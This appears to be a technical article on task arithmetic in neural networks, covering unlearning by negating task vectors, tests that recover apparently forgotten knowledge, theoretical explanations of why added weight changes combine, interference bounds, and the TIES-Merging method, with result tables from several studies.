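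Machine unlearning researchers work on the harder problem of making a model forget some of its training data, such as one person's private information, while keeping other data of the same kind. Their ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so they retrain small models and use those as the standard of comparison.

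Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested negation on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on all the authors and then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For the task vector, they fine-tuned the original model on only the data to forget. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a memorized answer from its first few words. The results for the model with 1 billion weights, averaged over the three amounts of data, were:

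| Model | Extraction strength, data to forget | Extraction strength, data to keep | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Negation | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Negation with a coefficient for each weight | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |

Negation removed the unwanted answers about as well as retraining did, but it also removed most of what the model had memorized about the other invented authors. The 3-billion-weight model showed the same pattern: its extraction strength on the data it was meant to keep fell from 0.884 to 0.304. Knowledge about real authors and world facts largely survived, so a control task built from general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

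Cai and colleagues traced the problem to individual weights. For most of the weights that negation changed most, the change pointed in the direction that raises the loss on the data to keep. Their remedy (the last row of the table) multiplies the change to each weight by

|g_f| ÷ (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f and g_r are the slopes of the loss on the data to forget and the data to keep. A weight that matters mainly for the data to keep then changes little. The remedy recovers part of the loss, but a large gap to the retrained model remains.

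Plain negation in this comparison subtracted the full vector (λ = 1). A smaller shared coefficient could also work reasonably well, but the results depended heavily on its exact value. The review *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also lists sensitivity to such settings as the method's main drawback.

Image classifiers show the same trade-off. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) removed groups of five classes from classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. For classifiers that started from pre-trained weights, negation lowered accuracy on the unwanted classes to 2.3%, close to the 0% that retraining achieved. But accuracy on test images of the other classes was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, test accuracy after removing cats and dogs was 62.6% with negation and 74.5% with retraining. Negation took 4 seconds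 on CIFAR-100, while methods that train the model on false labels took almost two minutes.

A more elaborate version fine-tunes several models on the unwanted data with different settings, merges only the weight changes whose signs agree across all of them, and subtracts the result. In the same experiments, this raised test accuracy by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on Tiny ImageNet.

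Tang and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap. A vector trained on the unwanted classes also changes how the network responds to inputs from the others. Their own method does not train a separate forgetting vector. It takes the full model's task vector τ and, layer by layer, looks for a part τ_F to subtract that minimizes

‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + μ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

P_F and P_R project onto the main directions of the layer's inputs for the data to forget and the data to keep, and μ and γ are constants. The first term asks that the remaining weight change have little effect on the unwanted inputs, and the second that the subtracted part have little effect on the inputs to keep. The third term limits the size of the edit. In the exact solution, each direction used for forgetting gets a weight of

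1 ÷ (1 + γ + μσ²)

where σ is 0 if the direction is absent from the inputs to keep and 1 if they share it completely. Plain negation makes no such distinction. With this method, the best test accuracies were 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 73.6% on Tiny ImageNet, both within about a point of retraining.

In the CIFAR-100 classifier, the overlap fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early layers to 0.4–0.6 near the output. Early layers detect edges and textures, which all classes need. Leaving most of these layers unchanged did not weaken the forgetting, and it improved accuracy on the remaining classes by 2 to 5 points.

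*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Wu and Lee, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Wu and Lee observe that a model fine-tuned for one task often also learns to follow instructions, so subtracting its vector can damage both abilities. Their method compares each layer of the task vector with the change associated with instruction following. It gives a low coefficient to layers that resemble this change and a high one to layers specific to the task. In tests that included mathematics and programming, Wu and Lee report better selective forgetting than earlier methods, with little loss in the quality of the model's text. The method helps only if the two abilities are in different layers, because it scales all changes within a layer by the same coefficient.

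### Deletion or suppression

A model that no longer shows a behavior may still contain most of what it needs to produce it. Anyone who has the task vector can easily reverse the negation, since adding λτ back restores the starting model exactly. Someone with only the training data could fine-tune the edited model on it, which might well move the weights back in much the same direction. The removal's practical value depends on how much effort it takes to recover the behavior.

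Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tried to recover knowledge without any retraining. Their benchmark covers facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, both on direct questions and on questions that reach the same fact by another route, for example by ruling out the alternatives. They then tried three kinds of recovery on the questions that the model had apparently forgotten: sampling its answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, repeating key words in the question, and quantization, which rounds the weights to coarser values. For negation, the results were:

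| Model | Forgotten, direct questions | Forgotten, elimination questions | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by key words | Recovered by quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.9% | 25.8% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.0% | 31.6% | 32.5% | 29.9% | 56.8% |

The recovery rates in the table are for direct questions. The weaker forgetting on elimination questions may partly come from their format, because ruling out other candidates narrows down the answer. Quantization gives stronger evidence that knowledge remained, because rounding adds no information about the facts and can undo an edit only if the edit is small compared with the rounding steps. So after negation, the model still contained the knowledge for 39% to 66% of the apparently forgotten answers. Two of the other five methods did worse than negation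 on all three models. Quantization recovered 78% to 86% of the answers after gradient ascent, and 82% to 87% after negative preference optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Prefix-aware localized unlearning, which concentrates on the first words of an answer, did better than negation on all three models, with 0% to 51% recovered.

An edit can pass these tests and still fail when someone retrains the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to lower a language model's score on the unwanted data from 78.9 to zero. Quantization and special prompts recovered nothing, but further fine-tuning brought the score back to 78.2. The experiment did not test negation.

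Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, included negation in a retraining test. They tried to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from a language model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it for up to 100 steps on samples of that text. After 50 steps, the negation model scored 99.2 on a measure of word-for-word memorization. Negation had barely removed anything in the first place, so this score is not evidence of relearning. Negative preference optimization had removed much more, so its results show relearning more clearly. Between 50 and 100 steps, that model's score on questions about the books rose from 0.3 to 34.1, close to the negation model's 34.3.

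Negation thus removed too little knowledge in this experiment and too much in the one by Cai and colleagues. The difference may come from how each study made its task vector. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never seen the invented authors, so it had a lot to learn. They note that the benchmark used by Yan and colleagues measures the change from the full model, which already knows the text. A model that can recite a book has little left to learn from it, so further fine-tuning probably gives a small vector that contains little information about where the knowledge is. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes a method that may avoid this problem. The method first applies gradient ascent to the unwanted text, then fine-tunes the model on that text again and subtracts the weight change produced by this second step.

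Relearning does not by itself prove that the knowledge stayed in the weights, because the model may be learning it from scratch. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) controls for this in image classifiers by also attacking a model retrained without the unwanted class. That model's accuracy on the class started at zero, but after one kind of relearning attack it averaged about 66% on CIFAR-10, 70% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on Tiny ImageNet. Recovery to 70% on CIFAR-100 is therefore not evidence that an unlearned classifier retained the class. The control can recover much less in language models. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on a tenth of the data they had unlearned, and a model that had never seen any of that data before this fine-tuning still had a low extraction strength afterward.

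*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the size of a recovery is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies, so it compares checkpoints that have forgotten equally well.

None of these studies both chooses a negation coefficient at which the model has clearly forgotten and then briefly retrains that model alongside one that never saw the data. The quantization results show that negation leaves some knowledge in place. For the answers that rounding does not bring back, no one has yet shown whether negation deletes the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Measurements inside the image classifiers give some reason to doubt that it is deleted. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the network's internal features for unwanted and remaining classes, and compared it with the same distance in a retrained model. When they removed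 five classes of trees from the classifier with pre-trained weights, the mismatch averaged 67% after negation, up from 22% before any edit.

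## Why adding weights can add behaviors

The simplest candidate explanation for why task addition and negation often work is that fine-tuning changes the weights very little, and a network's output responds almost linearly to small weight changes. If the response were exactly linear, adding two task vectors would always add their effects.

### The linear explanation

Let f(x; θ) be one output of the network, such as its score for a particular class, for the input x and the weights θ. The gradient g(x) lists how steeply this output rises with each weight at the starting weights θ₀. The first-order Taylor expansion uses these slopes to predict the output after a weight change τ:

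f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀτ

The product g(x)ᵀτ multiplies each weight's change by its slope and sums the results. If the prediction were exact, adding the task vectors a and b would change the output by

g(x)ᵀ(a + b) = g(x)ᵀa + g(x)ᵀb

This is the sum of their separate effects, and it holds for every input and any scaling coefficients.

In theory, the linear approximation becomes exact, and stays exact throughout training, as a network's layers become infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, but fine-tuning often changes pre-trained weights only slightly. Several early papers on merging therefore suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning stays in this linear regime.

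Even if the effects of task vectors added exactly, the merged network could still perform poorly. Suppose the task vector for satellite images also changes the network's outputs on handwritten digits. In a linear model, a network merged from this vector and the one for digits shows the unwanted change in full, even though the two vectors don't interact. A complete explanation therefore has to cover both why effects add and why each vector changes the outputs so little on other tasks' inputs.

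### The second-order interaction

The next term of the Taylor expansion is ½τᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. For the combined update a + b, the term becomes

½(a + b)ᵀH(a + b) = ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb

The terms ½aᵀHa and ½bᵀHb also appear when each update is applied alone. The term aᵀHb appears only when both are applied, so it is the interaction between them, up to corrections of third order and higher.

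The function f = w₁ × w₂ outputs 1 at the weights (1, 1). Adding the update a = (1, 0) raises the output to 2, and so does adding b = (0, 1) instead. If the two effects were additive, applying both updates would give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the weights become (2, 2) and the output is 4. For this function, H has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so aᵀHb = 1, which is the difference between 4 and 3. The same formula gives the extra 2x in the two-weight model from the first section.

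Scaling coefficients below 1 reduce the interaction between two task vectors more than they reduce the vectors' first-order effects. Multiplying both vectors by λ multiplies the first-order effects by λ and the interaction by λ². At λ = 0.3, the effects fall to 30% and the interaction to 9%. Larger merges also have more pairs that can interact, and eight task vectors form 28 pairs. Both patterns fit the results for CLIP, where the best coefficients were often between 0.3 and 0.5 and interference grew with the size of the merge. Interactions may not be responsible, though, because interference can also occur in a linear model.

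### Orthogonal task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues had a different explanation, speculating that task vectors can be combined because they are nearly orthogonal. They measured this for CLIP with the cosine similarity between task vectors,

aᵀb ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The largest similarities were between related tasks, namely the three that involve reading digits (MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB) and the two sets of satellite images.

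The product example is a counterexample to this conjecture, because its updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but interact. Parallel updates can add exactly. If both a and b are (1, 0), the combined weights are (3, 1) and the output is 3, as additivity predicts. Cosine similarity depends on aᵀb, while the interaction depends on aᵀHb, and H can link a weight that only a changes to a weight that only b changes.

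We would also expect unrelated vectors to be nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in the weight space of a ViT-B model typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of around 0.0001. The higher similarities between related tasks are more informative and not necessarily a bad sign. Ilharco and colleagues recall an earlier finding that applying the MNIST vector alone sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN.

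When plain gradient descent trains a linear model on task A, the resulting vector a is a weighted sum of the gradients g(x) for A's training inputs. If b has no effect on the model's outputs for those inputs, then g(x)ᵀb = 0 for each of them, so aᵀb = 0. Two vectors that do not interfere must therefore be orthogonal in this setting. Orthogonal vectors can still interfere, however, because aᵀb can also be zero when b raises some of A's outputs and lowers others. Near-orthogonality is thus compatible with clean addition but is weak evidence for it.

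### Testing the linear explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP fine-tunes in the linear regime. They inserted the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the first-order formula, a step called post-hoc linearization. The linearized model and the real network would have performed alike if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, but the linearized model was considerably less accurate on single tasks for all three sizes of CLIP.

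Merging might still use only the linear part of what each model learned, even if good single-task accuracy needs the rest. To test this, the researchers added all eight task vectors in both the linear and full versions, choosing the best scaling coefficient for each. With ViT-B/32, the linear part alone raised accuracy by 8.7 points, to 57.1%, compared with 23.0 points for the full network. For the two larger models, it gave about half of the full improvement. In these tests, the linear part explains some of the gain from adding task vectors in CLIP, but the nonlinear part matters at least as much.

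### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed weight disentanglement as the property that task arithmetic really needs. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of inputs for the different tasks, with no overlap between them, and let α₁, α₂ and so on be the scaling coefficients. A network is weight disentangled for these tasks if the merged model's output on x is

- f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t
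- f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

Each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs, so on those inputs the merged model produces the same outputs as it would if only that task's vector had been added.

Disentanglement does not require linearity. For example, a model that multiplies digit images by w₁² and satellite images by w₂² is not linear in its weights, but it is disentangled because each weight affects only one kind of image. A model that multiplies every image by w₁ + w₂ is linear in its weights but not disentangled, because each weight affects both kinds of image.

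Real networks can only approximate the property. To measure how far two task vectors depart from it, the researchers defined the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = the sum over both tasks of the share of that task's inputs on which the merged model predicts a different class from the model with only that task's vector

If merging changes 5% of the predictions on one task and 10% on the other, the error is 0.15. For ViT-B/32, the error was very low in a region around the starting weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. Post-hoc linearization enlarged this region.

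Some of this low error is automatic, because with coefficients near zero all the models are nearly identical to the pre-trained one and their predictions hardly differ. Low error is useful evidence only when the coefficients are large enough to improve performance on the tasks. The measure also doesn't account for whether predictions are right, so a merge that corrects a mistake raises the error as much as one that creates a mistake. It covers only the inputs of the two tasks, so it cannot detect side effects on a control task.

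### Linearized fine-tuning

Post-hoc linearization makes the network more disentangled but less accurate, because ordinary fine-tuning chose the task vectors for a different function. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the first-order approximation itself. This linearized fine-tuning finds the weight changes that work best in the linear formula, and on most single tasks it came close to ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the eight task vectors gave the following accuracies, with normalized accuracy in parentheses:

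| Task addition | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 75.5% (80.0%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Post-hoc linearization | 57.1% (81.9%) | 65.0% (85.2%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5% (85.4%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

Post-hoc linearization has high normalized accuracy partly because its single-task models are weak. Linearized fine-tuning is more convincing because it improved on standard fine-tuning in both normalized and plain accuracy, with plain accuracy 3.4 to 5.8 points higher.

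For negation, the researchers chose the coefficient that lowered accuracy on the target task most while preserving at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy. The table gives average target accuracy, with ImageNet accuracy in parentheses:

| Task negation | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% (63.4%) | 55.2% (68.3%) | 64.4% (75.5%) |
| Standard fine-tuning | 24.0% (60.7%) | 19.2% (64.6%) | 18.0% (72.5%) |
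| Post-hoc linearization | 14.8% (60.3%) | 10.8% (64.8%) | 12.1% (71.8%) |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 10.9% (60.8%) | 11.3% (64.8%) | 7.9% (72.5%) |

Subtracting task vectors reduced accuracy on the target task more in both linearized versions than in the standard one, with a similar drop in ImageNet accuracy. A possible reason is that in a linear model, subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect of adding it. In an ordinary network, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½τᵀHτ, keeps its sign when τ is reversed, so the two effects are not exact opposites.

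The linear model must be trained and run in its linearized form, which multiplies the compute required by a constant factor. Its advantage in task addition was also smallest for ViT-L/14, the largest model tested, and larger models were more disentangled to begin with. Later training methods are designed to encourage disentanglement in other ways.

### Random starting weights

To find out whether disentanglement comes from pre-training or is common to all deep networks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated task addition with randomly initialized image models. The ViT-B/32 model scored 5.3% before training. Copies fine-tuned separately on each of the eight tasks averaged 48.5%, but the merged model scored 5.5%. At the other two model sizes, the merged models also scored about the same as untrained ones.

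In the same test with linearized fine-tuning, the single-task ViT-B/32 models averaged 27.8% and the merged model scored 3.8%. The vectors' effects on a linearized network's outputs add exactly, so a lack of additivity cannot have caused this failure. Each vector must have changed the outputs on the other tasks' inputs enough to ruin the predictions. The single-task skills were weak to start with, which probably made them easier to disrupt, but the experiment shows that linearity without separation between tasks is not enough for merging to work.

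### Localized kernel eigenfunctions

For linearized networks, the separation between tasks can be traced to the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients for two inputs:

k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)

A small training step that raises the output on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to this number. If the number is zero, training on x′ does not change the output on x.

For example, the kernel might be 1 between a digit image and itself, 1 between a satellite image and itself, and 0.5 between the two. Training one copy of the model on the digit image until that image's output rises by 1 also raises the satellite image's output by 0.5. Training a second copy on the satellite image until that image's output rises by 1 also raises the digit image's output by 0.5. The effects add exactly, so adding the two task vectors raises both outputs by 1.5 instead of the intended 1. A scaling coefficient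 of two thirds would correct the error in this symmetrical case. If the kernel between the two images were 0, no correction would be needed.

Eigenfunctions extend this idea to many images. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of output changes across all inputs, and whatever a linearized network learns is a sum of these patterns in different amounts. In the example with overlap, one pattern raises both outputs, and a second raises one output and lowers the other. Without overlap, the network can use localized patterns, one affecting only the digit and another affecting only the satellite image.

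Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a linearized network can do task arithmetic if it represents each task using only patterns that are zero outside that task's inputs. They then looked for such patterns in ViT-B/32, using RESISC45, a dataset of satellite images, as the trained task and Cars as the control. For each image, they summed the squared values of the patterns that the network uses for RESISC45. The totals were significantly higher on satellite images than on cars, as expected if the patterns are concentrated on the trained task's inputs.

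Localized patterns are sufficient but not always necessary, because patterns that spread over several tasks can cancel out on inputs where no change should occur. The kernel also describes only the linearized network. It may help explain why ordinary CLIP models merge well, but those models get much of their benefit from nonlinear effects that this analysis leaves out.

### Explanation or restatement

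The definition of weight disentanglement restates successful task arithmetic. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define task arithmetic as the property that each vector leaves the outputs outside its own task unchanged. They define weight disentanglement as the property that the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each task, and note that the two definitions are trivially equivalent. It is therefore circular to say that merging works because the network is weight disentangled, since both mean that the vectors do not interfere.

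The experiments go beyond the definition by showing that this separation can exist without linearity, that it depends on pre-training, and that a training method that increases it also improves merging. They do not explain how pre-training produces the separation, which the researchers leave as an open question. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, likewise presents the link between weight directions and tasks as an empirical finding.

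The definition is also too strict for some useful merges. If adding the MNIST vector improves accuracy on SVHN, the network is not disentangled for those tasks, even though the improvement is desirable. The definition does not fit dispositions well either, because it assumes that tasks have separate inputs. A model trained to be more sycophantic and a model trained to be more toxic may both change their answers to the same question. For such a pair, the interaction between the two weight changes on shared inputs is more relevant, and researchers have to measure it directly.

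### Proved conditions for a small transformer

A stronger explanation would use facts about the tasks themselves to predict which ones can be combined. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* for a simplified nonlinear version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. Their model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a small two-layer network. Each task is a yes-or-no classification with its own pattern μ. An input contains copies of μ, copies of its opposite −μ, and irrelevant patterns, and the answer depends on whether μ or −μ is more common.

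The relation between two tasks is then a single number, α = μ₁ᵀμ₂. Positive values mean that the tasks are aligned, so learning one helps with the other. Negative values mean that they are contradictory, and zero means that they are irrelevant to each other. Li and colleagues added the first task vector in full and the second with a coefficient λ, and proved the following:

| Relation | Learning both tasks | Forgetting the second task |
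|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | Works if λ is at least about 1 | Works if λ is zero or negative |
| Aligned (α > 0) | Works if λ is at least about 1 − α | Possible only if the alignment is weak |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | Works for a range of negative λ |

In all the cases that work, the magnitude of λ must not be too large, because the error on the first task can grow with it. The proofs also assume large enough training batches, enough training steps and a wide enough network.

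These results cover both tasks that merge well and contradictory tasks, where a good merge is impossible. But the training in the proofs starts from small random weights, the setting in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that merging fails in real image models. The difference probably arises because the inputs in the proofs already consist of clean, separate patterns. A real network has to learn to extract such patterns from pixels or words, and it probably learns much of this during pre-training. The theorem thus assumes part of the separation that an explanation of task arithmetic in large models must explain.

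Li and colleagues tested the predictions on a pre-trained image model with colored handwritten digits. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. The second task used random colors (irrelevant), nearly the same colors (aligned) or the reverse colors (contradictory). The best merges gave these accuracies:

| Relation | Goal | Best λ | First task | Second task |
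|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Learn both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Irrelevant | Forget the second | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Learn both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Forget the second | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Learn both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | Forget the second | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The pattern agrees with the theory. The results for forgetting also suggest that subtracting the second vector left a model that relies on color and ignores the shape of the digit. A model that looked only at color would score 95% on the first task and 50%, 90% or 5% on the three versions of the second, almost exactly the accuracies in the table. The model that scored 5% still had information about the second task, since reversing its answers would give 95%.

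In another test, a new task resembled one trained task and contradicted another. Adding 1.2 times the first task's vector and subtracting 0.6 times the second's gave 91.7% on the new task, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two fine-tuned models and 92.2% for a model trained on the new task. Li and colleagues also proved that such combinations can work for new tasks whose pattern partly overlaps with known ones. The proof gives some theoretical support for combining vectors when a task has no training data, but it assumes that the known patterns are orthogonal.

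### Task vectors as gradients

A third account compares merging with joint training. Crisostomi argues that, under standard assumptions, task vectors can be interpreted as approximate gradients, and that the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) has the most influence.

The idea is easiest to see for a single step of gradient descent on each task's full dataset. If Lₜ is the loss on task t and η is the learning rate, the task vector is −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The sum of the task vectors is

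−η∇L₁(θ₀) − η∇L₂(θ₀) = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)(θ₀)

After one step of fine-tuning on each task, adding the weight changes is exactly equivalent to one step of joint training on the sum of the losses. This doesn't require the weight changes to be orthogonal or the tasks to have separate inputs.

The two differ from the second step on. In joint training, the second step for task 1 starts from weights that task 2 has also changed, so it can compensate for those changes. In separate training, it cannot. To leading order, the difference after two steps is

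η²(H₁∇L₂ + H₂∇L₁)

where H₁ and H₂ are the second derivatives of the two losses. The mismatch is small if one task's update barely changes the slope of the other task's loss.

Real fine-tuning departs from these assumptions. It uses small random batches, often for thousands of steps, and popular optimizers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight, so the sum of two separate updates no longer equals the update from training on both tasks together. Still, the explanation fits the results in the section on task addition, where task vectors settled into their final direction early and shorter training produced better merges. Horoi and colleagues attributed the second result to memorization late in training, and both effects could contribute.

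Even in the exact case, a joint gradient step small enough to lower the combined loss can raise the loss on one task if the tasks' gradients conflict. The gradient account therefore explains why merging can resemble joint training, but it doesn't imply that every skill will survive.

### Interference bounds

A bound on interference can apply to any collection of task vectors, however developers obtained them. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, limits how much worse the merged model can be on task k than the model fine-tuned for it. Let d be the difference between the merged weights and that model's weights:

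d = (λₖ − 1)τₖ + the sum of λⱼτⱼ over all other tasks j

The increase in the loss on task k is then at most

½dᵀHₖd + ε‖d‖ + (ρ/6)‖d‖³

Here Hₖ contains the second derivatives of the task's loss at its fine-tuned weights, while the H in the interaction term contains second derivatives of the output at the starting weights. The loss can be curved even when the network's output is linear in its weights, so this bound also covers interference that occurs when the interaction term is zero.

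The bound assumes that the loss is smooth throughout a region containing all the models. The constant ε limits how steep the loss still is after fine-tuning, and ρ limits how quickly the curvature changes. If the loss is exactly quadratic and each model has reached its minimum, the last two terms vanish and the bound becomes an equality.

In that case, merging two tasks with both coefficients at 1 raises the loss on task 1 by ½τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂. This increase depends on how far τ₂ moves the weights in directions to which task 1 is sensitive, not on the angle between the two task vectors. Suppose the loss on task 1 has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 100 along the second, and let τ₁ = (1, 0). An orthogonal vector τ₂ = (0, 1) raises the loss on task 1 by 50, while a parallel vector τ₂ = (1, 0) raises it by 0.5. As in the product example, orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for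 a clean merge.

The quadratic formula's accuracy for real losses is less clear. Moayedikia tested it on a classifier with only 15 weights, for which the second derivatives can be computed exactly. The formula's median error was 2.9% with the second vector at a tenth of its full strength and 22% at full strength. At full strength, the complete bound was typically 1.8 times the actual increase in loss.

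In a larger test, Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT on four text tasks, merged five pairs of models with four methods, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Computing the exact curvature of BERT would take too much computation, so he estimated it from statistics that the Adam optimizer records during training. The predicted increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual increases. The squared distance between the merged and fine-tuned weights, which ignores curvature, had a higher correlation of 0.39.

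The experiment therefore gives no evidence that curvature matters more than distance in a model of this size. The curvature estimate may have been too crude, or the quadratic formula may not hold over such large weight changes, and the data are not enough to tell which. In 73 of the 240 measurements, the merged model also had a lower validation loss than the model fine-tuned for the task, which the quadratic formula cannot produce with the curvature estimates used. Until someone can estimate the relevant curvature better, the length of the weight change is a more practical warning sign than the curvature.

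## How TIES-Merging handles redundant changes and sign conflicts

The interference bound in the previous section depends on the curvature of each task's loss, which is hard to estimate for a large model. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that needs only the size and sign of each weight's changes. The name is short for "trim, elect sign and merge".

### Two sources of interference

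Yadav and colleagues attribute interference partly to redundant changes. Fine-tuning changes many weights, but most of these changes hardly affect performance on the task. Suppose one task requires a weight to rise by 0.8, while the vectors for two other tasks barely change it. Averaging the three vectors raises the weight by only about 0.27, a third of what the first task requires.

A plain sum avoids this dilution, but merges of many task vectors usually work best with a scaling coefficient well below 1, which shrinks every change, including those that matter to only one task.

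The other source is sign conflicts. If one task vector raises a weight by 0.9 and another lowers it by 0.5, their sum raises it by 0.4. The first task then gets less than half of its change, and the second gets a change in the wrong direction. Two opposite changes of equal size cancel completely.

### The algorithm

TIES-Merging has four steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of values with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
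2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed values from all tasks and take the sign of the total. One large change can therefore outweigh several small ones.
3. **Average the agreeing values.** For each weight, average only the nonzero values that have the elected sign. Yadav and colleagues call this the disjoint mean.
4. **Scale.** Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient λ and add it to the starting weights.

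Without held-out data for tuning, Yadav and colleagues recommend k = 20 and λ = 1.

For example, take three task vectors for a model with four weights, and keep the two largest values of each:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.02 |
| Task B | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| Task C | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Plain sum | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.65 |
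| Mean | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Task A, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Task B, trimmed | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Task C, trimmed | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The elected sign is positive for all four weights. Each weight then has one agreeing value, which TIES keeps at full size.

TIES also discards two large changes. On the third weight, C's 0.7 outweighs A's −0.6, which is task A's second-largest change, so the merged model moves that weight in the wrong direction for A. A's 0.9 outweighs task B's −0.5 in the same way. The sign chosen for the third weight also depends on trimming B's −0.1, which the method treats as negligible. If TIES had kept it, the positive and negative totals would both have been 0.7.

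In this example, the TIES result is farther from all three fine-tuned models than the plain sum is. Its distance from A's model is 1.61, compared with 1.26 for the sum. Distance was a useful warning sign in the previous section, so using TIES is a gamble that losing some changes entirely does less harm than weakening all of them.

### Evidence that large changes matter most

Yadav and colleagues tested their assumptions on eleven models fine-tuned from T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. The fine-tuning method, (IA)³, freezes the network and trains only a small set of multipliers for its intermediate values. When they reset all but the largest 20% of the changes, average performance stayed about the same.

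They then randomly reversed the signs of some changes. Performance fell steadily as they reversed more of the largest 20% or 30%, and the drop was catastrophic when they reversed most of them. Reversing the remaining 80% or 70% had little effect.

The second experiment doesn't separate the importance of a change's sign from that of its size. Reversing a change moves the weight by twice the size of the change, so reversing large changes moves the model much farther than reversing small ones. Both experiments support trimming, but only for task vectors far smaller than those of full fine-tuning.

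### Results compared with other methods

Yadav and colleagues compared TIES with task arithmetic, simple averaging and two methods that use data to decide how to combine the weights. Fisher merging averages the models weight by weight, counting a model's value more heavily if its predictions are more sensitive to that weight. RegMean chooses each linear layer's merged weights to minimize the squared difference between the layer's outputs and those of the same layer in the individual models, on each model's own task inputs.

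The tests covered the eleven (IA)³ models, fully fine-tuned T5 models for seven text tasks, and CLIP models for the eight image tasks from earlier sections. Average scores, in percent, were:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | T5-base | T5-large | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task models | 90.5 | 94.2 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 |
| Joint training | 88.9 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| Averaging | 65.8 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
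| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 73.2 | 73.5 | – |
| TIES, default settings | 72.4 | 86.0 | 69.7 | 74.4 | – |
| Fisher merging | 68.3 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| RegMean | 71.8 | 83.7 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 58.0 |
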